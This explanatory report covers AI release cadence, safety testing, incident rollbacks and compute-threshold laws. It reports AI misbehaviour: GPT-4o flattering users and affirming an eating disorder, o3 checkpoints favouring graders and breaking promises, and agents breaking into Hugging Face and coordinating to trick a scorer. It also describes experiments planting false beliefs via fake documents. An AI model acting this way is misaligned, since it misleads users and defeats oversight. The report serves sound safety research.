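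Some evidence suggests that the faster pace has not simply pushed safety work aside. In 2025, Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out in the same month as the model's public release, and has sections on independent testing for weapons risks, cybersecurity and manipulation. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary testing before release, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry in a software directory. But a prompt report doesn't guarantee that testers had enough time.

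Developers' safety frameworks, their policies for testing models for severe risks, were at first better suited to large and infrequent steps. Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests whenever effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute counts a better algorithm as extra computation. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered every frontier model it planned to release, with automated tests for most purposes and slower expert studies where needed. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists two revisions of Google's framework by September 2025, so the early triggers may not reflect what developers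 do now.

A rule based on growth can let many small increases through. If each release raises effective compute by a quarter, six releases multiply it by 3.8, and only the seventh reaches the fourfold trigger. At one release every 16 days, that takes more than three months. OpenAI's rule avoids this gap, but it requires more tests as releases become more frequent, which encourages the company to rely on cheap, automated tests. A compromise would be to compare each model with the last one that had a full assessment, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.

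Tests are also becoming harder to build. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Public models now succeed about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Checking that such a long test is fair requires paying skilled people to spend days on it, and the developer may release another model before they finish. Frequent releases shorten the interval between tests only if the testers can keep up.

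### If AI speeds up AI research

The time available could shrink much further if AI systems take over AI research. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software used to make AI, and the resulting better systems improve it faster still. It asks whether the need for large training runs would hold this progress back, since a new method may be useless until the developer has trained a new model with it. Forethought assumed this training takes about three months.

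Its simple model starts with an estimate that the efficiency of AI software must double about five times before research goes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which the developer can achieve with one further doubling, by training an equally good model with half the computation. The pace therefore doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five. Training runs get steadily shorter, and the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer than it would without retraining.

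The effect on testing depends heavily on the starting estimate. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every twelve months and a thorough test takes five weeks. After the pace has doubled three times, a generation lasts about six and a half weeks and a training run takes eleven days. After a fourth doubling, the next generation arrives before testing of the last one is finished. On Forethought's central estimate, three doublings of pace require 18 doublings of efficiency, a roughly 260,000-fold improvement, and software may reach some limit long before that. In Forethought's most aggressive case, the pace doubles after every two doublings of efficiency, so three doublings of pace require only a 64-fold improvement.

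AI could also speed up testing, perhaps enough for automated testers to keep up with automated researchers. But some faults appear only after people have used a model for some time. If a fault takes four months to appear, a developer that starts a new generation every six and a half weeks will have started two or three more by then.

Forethought also built a spreadsheet model of a sudden change, in which AI takes over the research while training runs are still long. It calculates the time until capability becomes infinite in the equations, though some real limit would have stopped progress by then. With middling assumptions, this takes five months if developers can use every improvement immediately, ten months if they must keep retraining and the first run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days. Forethought calls the work a rough research note. The model leaves out improvements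 that need no retraining, such as better post-training, so progress could be faster than it estimates.

Long training runs would then give testers, companies and governments more time to notice that something was going wrong and respond. In Forethought's example, cutting the first run from 100 days to 30 shortens that time by six months. Lockwood prefers short runs because a developer learns of a failure sooner. He is probably right about a single faulty model, but his argument leaves out this loss of time.

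## Small, frequent updates: the CrowdStrike failure and the GPT-4o rollback

Even Google's Gemini 4 releases were slow by the standards of ordinary software. Many software teams release changes several times a day and consider small, frequent updates both faster and safer than large ones. Two failures show the limits of that view. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a tiny update that crashed 8.5 million computers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

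### Why software teams release in small batches

The idea of working in small batches comes from lean manufacturing, according to *What do DevOps people mean when they talk about small batches?*, an article for software engineers. It gives the example of a carpenter who needs 50 pieces of timber of the same length. If the carpenter cuts all 50 before measuring any, one wrong setting could ruin them all.

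Suppose a software team makes 20 changes a month and each has a 2 per cent chance of breaking something. If the team releases all 20 together, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If something breaks, engineers have to work out which of the 20 changes caused it. If they reverse the whole release to restore the service, they lose the good changes along with the bad one. If they release the changes one at a time, the latest change is the most likely cause and they can reverse it alone. The team makes an average of 0.4 mistakes a month either way, but each mistake is easier to trace and undo when the changes are released separately.

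Teams can also limit how many people a fault reaches. In a staged release, they send a change to a small group of users first, watch what happens, and then extend it to larger groups. Some also build in a switch that turns a new feature off without another release.

DORA's *Working in small batches* adds that small batches protect a team from the sunk-cost fallacy. (DORA is a research programme, now part of Google, that has studied software teams since 2014.) It advises teams to finish each piece of work within hours or a couple of days. It also warns them not to regroup small pieces into one big release, because that delays the feedback they were trying to get.

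### What DORA's surveys can and can't show

The programme's latest annual report, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative material. The newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership gives the main results in *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?*, and they show that few teams come close to the ideal.

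| Measure | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| How often the organisation releases | several times a day: 16.2% | less than once a month: 23.9% |
| Time from finished code to release | under an hour: 9.4% | over a week: 43.5% |
| Share of releases that cause a failure | 2% or less: 8.5% | over 16%: 39.5% |
| Time to restore service after a failure | under an hour: 21.3% | over a week: 15.3% |

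DORA maintains that speed and stability are not a trade-off, because for most teams the two go together. This gives some support to making small updates, but a survey like this is weak evidence that they cause the stability.

The numbers are respondents' own estimates. DORA's *Survey Questions* asks roughly what percentage of changes degrade the service, how long recovery generally takes, and how many changes go into a typical release. Someone who thinks well of their team may give flattering answers to all three questions. Cause could also run the other way, since a team with good automated tests can safely release often and would have few failures on any schedule. Part of the link may also be arithmetic. In the example above, splitting up the monthly release cuts the failure rate per release from 33 per cent to 2 per cent, although the team is no better at avoiding mistakes.

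The failure rate has also never fitted the theory well. In DORA's first study, in 2014, it did not correlate significantly with the other measures. RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025), a review by an analyst firm that has Google as a client, reports that it remained an outlier. In 2024 DORA moved recovery time from its stability measures to its throughput measures, which include release frequency. The firmer finding, then, is that teams that release quickly also recover quickly. This makes sense, because a team usually repairs a fault by releasing something. The link between release speed and recovery speed matters more for correction than the failure rate does.

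In the 2024 survey, teams that used more AI reported lower throughput and lower stability. A year later, heavier AI use went with higher throughput, as RedMonk notes, but still with more instability. *Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey of DORA, reports that engineers often spend the time they save on writing code on checking it instead. DORA recommends small batches as a remedy for the instability. But the results it cites for combining AI with small batches are about better products and less friction at work, so they do not directly test whether small batches reduce instability.

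### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches for attacks on large organisations' computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. It released new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small data files that told the program which suspicious behaviour to look for. It did not release these files in stages, and customers could not choose to stay on older ones.

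The underlying fault was in the program, and it stayed hidden for almost five months. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version that could detect attacks on the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the new feature's definition listed 21 items of information for Falcon to check, but the code supplied only 20.

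This did no harm as long as the data files had a wildcard, meaning "accept anything", in the 21st position, because Falcon then did not need to read the missing item. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there. So did the four sets of instructions that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April, which worked normally.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more sets of instructions, and one of them specified what the 21st item should contain. A separate program checked instructions before release, but it passed these because it was also built on the assumption that Falcon would have 21 items. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read the 21st item, went past the end of the list into invalid memory, and crashed Windows.

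CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. Many of the affected machines ran critical services, and airlines were still recovering the next day.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but it did not repair the others. Falcon loads early in Windows startup so that it can catch malware that also starts early. A machine with the bad file could therefore crash again before it could download a good one. Somebody had to start the machine in safe mode, in which Windows loads only the essentials, and delete the file. Microsoft released a USB repair tool, but SecurityWeek reported that making the drive required a working Windows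 computer and administrator privileges. At ten minutes a machine, 8.5 million repairs would take about 1.4 million hours. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file very quickly, but customers had to wait far too long before they could use their computers again. The update's small size may well have helped engineers identify the cause so quickly, but it didn't limit the harm, because the update went everywhere at once and the machines had to be repaired one at a time.

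If CrowdStrike had released the file in stages, starting with 1 per cent of the machines that eventually crashed and waiting to see what happened, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun releasing its data files this way, with a pause after each stage, and lets customers decide when and where to install them. It also tests every field with something other than a wildcard, and has added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. However, these files protect customers against new attacks, so releasing them in stages leaves most customers exposed for longer.

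The earlier successes made CrowdStrike too confident. It lists them among its reasons for sending out the July update, along with the March tests and its trust in the checking program. None of the four earlier sets of instructions had used the faulty part of Falcon, so their success was no evidence that it worked. A long series of small updates can leave the same fault untested.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

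OpenAI did try its GPT-4o update on a small group of users first, and the trial made the company more confident in a faulty model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. (Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to please its user at the expense of honesty or good advice.)

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, it repeated only the post-training. It trained the model first on examples of ideal answers and then with reinforcement learning, which combined scores, called reward signals, from several sources. Engineers often tested many small adjustments separately before combining them in one new model.

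The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was an extra reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on user approval. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted total.

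| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (before the update) | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% (either of two changes alone) | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% (both changes together) | 6.8 | 7.2 |

An engineer who tested either change alone would find that honesty was still favored. Only the two changes together reverse that result, so OpenAI depended on its tests of the finished update.

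Most of those tests went well, including OpenAI's standard sets of questions, some of which were about behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test, which compared it with the existing one, also seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

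Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its change in tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A larger trial of the same kind might not have helped OpenAI. Many users enjoy flattery, at least for a while, so it will tend to look like an improvement in a test based on approval. Testing the model on a hundred times as many people would only have measured their approval more precisely. CrowdStrike's fault would have been obvious on the first few machines, but OpenAI needed to measure something other than user approval.

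OpenAI found that the model, besides complimenting users excessively, validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* says the model endorsed harmful statements. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

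### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

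The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI took longer than CrowdStrike to recognise its mistake, but once it had restored the old model on its own servers, users had nothing to repair on their own computers. The rollback could not undo what had happened in the meantime. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and some of them may already have acted on bad advice.

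That first account blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Only the second, on 2 May, disclosed the testers' unease and the decision to go ahead anyway. It also promised several changes:

- tests for sycophancy before each release;
- the power to block a release over behaviour such as dishonesty or a bad personality, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement;
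- an optional early trial for users who want to give detailed feedback;
- public notes on every update, including its known limitations.

OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It concluded afterwards that no launch is small. The changes it promised address the fault it had just found, and the company acknowledged that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use.

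### Removing GPT-4o

In April, users had complained until OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4o with another. In August they complained until it brought the model back.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. It had reason to think this was an improvement, since its own tests had found GPT-5 much less sycophantic. But many users missed GPT-4o's warmth. Some had built working habits around it, and others regarded it as a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get it back, and the company restored it within days. Altman later wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technologies, and that suddenly withdrawing models they relied on had been a mistake.

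The size of the training run can't explain the difference between April and August, because both decisions concerned the same model and OpenAI only had to change which weights its servers used. Users wanted the April change, but many didn't want the August one. Developers had also complained when OpenAI removed the larger GPT-4.5 from its API in July, but they had been warned and were mostly choosing a tool for a product. GPT-4o's most committed users had no warning and lost something they talked to every day.

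Collingridge's four marks of an inflexible technology do not cover this kind of entrenchment. People could become attached to GPT-4o within months, without any special equipment. Its sycophancy may have contributed, because a model that agrees with people and praises them is likely to win some loyal defenders. If so, sycophancy is harder to correct than a fault that annoys everyone. But it would be unfair to attribute all the objections to flattery. Users who found GPT-4o better for creative writing had identified a real weakness in its replacement, and OpenAI corrected its own mistake by restoring the model.

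OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, when it gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It did so on 13 February, despite further protests. It explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates users' attachment, because free users could not choose GPT-4o, and 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's audience was still hundreds of thousands of people. Since August, OpenAI had made its newer models warmer and easier to customise, partly in response to feedback from GPT-4o's users.

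## Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3: a fault that grew during training

OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o partly because flattering answers scored well with users. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to pursue the score itself, which comes from a grader, the program or model that scores its answers. A reward-seeking model acts on what it believes its grader will reward, even when its users or developers want something else. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published evidence that this tendency had grown during the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They could measure this because OpenAI had kept checkpoints from the run.

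### Why ordinary tests can miss it

Suppose a grader rewards code that passes a set of tests, and the user wants code that works. If the tests are good, a model trying to help the user and a model trying to satisfy the grader will write the same code and get the same score. Their behaviour differs only where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4.

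Such direct tests are unreliable, because a capable model may recognise them. In some transcripts a model did what the user wanted because it had concluded that graders would reward that, so even a good result could come from reward-seeking. The model's written reasoning is also unreliable as a guide. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that an early and a late checkpoint mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and acted on it in 39 to 42 per cent. Those rates are too close to reveal much growth. Earlier work at OpenAI on "metagaming", its term for reasoning about oversight that lies outside the task, however, found an increase over the same run.

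### Giving a model false beliefs

Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about its grader to see whether its behaviour would change. They used another model to write thousands of fake news articles, memos and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones. A second set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained a separate copy of the checkpoint on each set. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed a model obeying, so the copies had no examples of obedience to imitate.

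The researchers needed two parties in conflict because an earlier version with only one party had failed. A model that learns that graders like a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. In one trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a coding style and concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law.

If *f* is a style, the measure is

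grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the other party the opposite) − (rate of *f* when their preferences are reversed)

If a model used single quotation marks 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 30 per cent in the second, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. For most comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They did this because a style the model already used 95 per cent of the time could rise by at most 5 percentage points, even if the effect was strong.

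### What the checkpoints showed

The researchers tested four checkpoints from a run that trained o3's capabilities, without safety training. They created conflicts between pairs of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three coding styles and two directions for each of the six pairs. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

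The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones in all three pairs that included it, while the gaps in the other three pairs changed comparatively little. So the model had not simply become more responsive to authority of any kind.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

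| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it was given any new beliefs, so documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little, while documents saying that it valued honesty made the model much more honest. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

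Testing only the last checkpoint would have found a large gap but could not have shown that it grew during training. The fake documents may have been more convincing about the grader than about the other parties, which would distort any single measurement but can't explain why the gap grew from one checkpoint to the next.

A developer that had this test during training could have stopped partway and changed how it scored the model. The test would have needed little computation. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens, so 36 copies needed about 720 million, compared with the 15.1 trillion on which the K2 Team pretrained its largest model. But the researchers didn't publish the method until 15 months after OpenAI released o3. The saved checkpoints preserved evidence of the fault, but finding it required a new kind of test.

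### How strong the evidence is

These checkpoints are not the o3 that customers used, so the results don't show how reward-seeking the released model was. The results also come from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Reward-seeking rose clearly on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results on the other two were mixed.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. The method nearly always identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to how that version was trained, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but they also have an interest in an explanation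 that doesn't fault their method.

A better check came from two models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, cheating raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that Kimi learned to cheat less thoroughly.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt, made for a training course, to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so it may never have developed the fault. The method could also have missed it, because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the documents right, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be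 hard to interpret.

### How a trait spreads without being the goal

OpenAI presumably never set out to reward o3 for thinking about its grader. A trait can still spread if attempts that have it tend to score higher. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised for evolution in 1970. Let *p* be the share of attempts that show the trait, *w*₁ their average reward, *w*₀ the average reward of the other attempts and *w̄* the average over all of them. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, one round changes the share by

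Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*w*₁ − *w*₀) / *w̄*

Suppose attempts that consider the grader earn an average reward of 0.6 and the rest earn 0.4. If half of all attempts consider the grader, one round of training raises their share by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.10, from 50 to 60 per cent. If their share starts at 1 per cent, it rises to about 1.5 per cent after one round, 7 per cent after five, 37 per cent after ten and 82 per cent after fifteen. A tester who looked after five rounds might dismiss the trait as rare, although the same training, unchanged, would spread it to most attempts within ten more rounds.

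*Trait Hitchhiking* tests the idea on a very simple artificial learner. The learner's reward depended only on the quality of its actions, and the researchers gave some actions a trait that was correlated with quality but earned no reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched these changes. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

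In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood propose a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. One prediction that matters a great deal for giant runs is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

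### Variety and size

A simplified example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a developer runs 20 rounds of training. In each environment, the model can learn a trick that works only there, and each round in that environment doubles the odds that the model uses the trick rather than making an ordinary attempt. Reward-seeking is less effective, so each round multiplies its odds by only 1.5, but it works in every environment, so its odds increase in every round.

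| Environments | Rounds in each | Odds of each trick multiplied by | Odds of reward-seeking multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 1,000,000 | about 3,300 |
| 2 | 10 | about 1,000 | about 3,300 |
| 4 | 5 | 32 | about 3,300 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | about 3,300 |

With one environment, the trick easily beats reward-seeking, but with two or more, reward-seeking grows faster. The number of rounds here affects only how far ahead the winning strategy gets.

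The example assumes that learning to please the grader in one environment makes the model more likely to do so in others. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a similar toy model, points out this condition. If that learning doesn't carry over, reward-seeking also gets only a few rounds in each environment, and the trick wins every time. The essay itself finds that enough variety in the environments lets reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it was before training.

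The o3 results can't show whether variety matters more than size, because longer training also exposes a model to more distinct problems. A direct test would give identical models the same amount of training, some on few environments and others on many, and compare their grader gaps.

If the prediction is right, it undermines a standard remedy, which is to vary the training tasks. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run right. A developer can correct this by moving the coin around, but that would not correct a reward-seeking model, which would work out what the new levels rewarded and do it. Adding more kinds of task might even strengthen the reward-seeking. Dividing the training into smaller runs would not help by itself, because the model would still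 end up training on the same variety of tasks.

### Repair by further training

More post-training is the cheapest way to correct a fault in a trained model, and it sometimes works well. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In tests, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

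Reward-seeking makes such a result hard to interpret. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned that graders now reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues report that this anti-scheming training generalized significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They see this as preliminary support for their worry that training against bad behaviour changes a reward-seeker's beliefs about the grader without changing the underlying habit.

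Rewarding good behaviour across many realistic situations is more promising. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction also improved behaviour on tests unlike the training. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, with only 100 training steps of 512 attempts each. The trained model was also better at resisting prompts that pushed it to adopt a bad persona. The effect was much weaker on other models, and they suspect that their training data were not good enough for those models or that newer models had less room to improve. Neither study shows that the method removes reward-seeking, since a model could learn to display good traits because graders reward them.

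A developer could intervene before reinforcement learning begins. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, examines how a model's state at that point affects what later training amplifies, including "rich-get-richer" effects in which an early lead grows. In the example above, cutting the initial share of grader-minded attempts from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would delay the spread by about six rounds, which is useful in a short run but makes little difference in a very long one.

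### Removing knowledge, and starting again

Some faults are knowledge that a model should not contain, such as how to make a biological weapon. Developers can try to remove this knowledge after training, a process called unlearning. Most methods suppress the knowledge without erasing it, so someone with the weights can often restore it with a little more training.

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data gives longer-lasting protection than adding safeguards afterwards. In 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological threats from a dataset and trained models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the knowledge, on 300 million tokens of such text, which was more than ten times as much as models protected only after pretraining could withstand. The filtering took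 less than 1 per cent of the training computation and did not harm the models' other abilities. However, it does not stop a model from using dangerous information that it finds in a document or through a search, and the developer must know before pretraining what to leave out. A developer that realises only afterwards has to pay for the whole run again.

Another method may need less computation. Lee and colleagues, also in 2025, first suppressed the unwanted knowledge in a model, then damaged a copy of its weights with random noise and trained the copy to imitate the suppressed model. On small artificial tasks, the result was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. If that held for a frontier model, the saving would be worthwhile, but the repair would still require a giant training run.

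Aside from mistakes in the basic design, retraining from the start makes most sense when the fault comes from pretraining and the developer can't rely on suppressing it. Dangerous knowledge in an open-weight model is the clearest case, because anyone with the weights can undo the suppression. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can also screen requests and answers, so it may reasonably leave the knowledge in the model.

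If reinforcement learning introduced a fault, as seems to have happened with o3, the developer should be able to fix it without new pretraining, by returning to a checkpoint from before that stage and repeating the stage with better graders. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning takes 10, about the proportion DeepSeek reported for its V3.2 model. Repeating reinforcement learning then takes 10 units, compared with 110 for repeating both stages. If reinforcement learning used as much computation as pretraining, repeating it would take 100 units, compared with 200 for both. The repair also works only if the developer understands the cause, because repeating the stage with the same environments and graders would probably produce the same fault.

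All these repairs take time, and a model can do harm inside the company before it is ready for release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used the board and spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. This resembles reward-seeking, but the resemblance does not show what caused it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour,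 and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, longer than the gap between many model releases in 2026.

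## Laws that single out the largest training runs

METR's investigators began work after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that apply earlier, in some cases before a developer has finished training. All four laws cover models mainly based on how much computation is used to train them, because very large runs are the easiest to monitor.

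### Why regulators count computation

The argument that large projects are easier to oversee is strongest here. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so a government that tracks both can find out who is training large models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that regulators can use scaling laws to forecast roughly what a run will produce and prepare for new risks. The burden falls on rich companies, and nobody has to monitor ordinary users.

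Frontier runs are also few enough that even a small agency could examine every one. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies could carry them out, and only once or twice a year. If the same progress came from thousands of small projects, the agency would first have to find them.

The approximate amount of computation is also one of the few things anyone can know about a model before it exists, because the developer has to reserve chips in advance. A regulator can't test the model's abilities until it has been trained, and sales figures come later still. A rule based on computation can therefore apply while, in Collingridge's account, people can still change a technology easily.

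### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law applies to a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for estimating the computation *C* used to train an ordinary language model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

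Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the American states' threshold of 10²⁶.

The same total can be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the run achieves. Nvidia's H100 chip has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, so 20,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would finish this run in about 53 days. If a developer ran that many chips for that long but reported only a quarter of the computation, a regulator who knew about the chips would have good reason to question the reported figure.

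The rule of thumb overestimates the training compute of a model divided into experts, because each token passes through only some of them. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion parameters per token, the total would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below all the thresholds.

### What the four laws require

| | EU: AI Act | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
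| Threshold (FLOP) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Who has the main duties | any company that puts such a model on the market | developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | as in California | as in California |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | "without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

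These laws impose duties on companies that train large models, but don't limit how large a run may be. The EU's duties begin earliest. A company must estimate the total computation used to train a model before the main pretraining run starts. If it expects to pass the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must then test the model, reduce any serious risks for as long as the model exists, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

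The American laws are very similar. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework covering catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. The amended New York law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires large developers to register with the state, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

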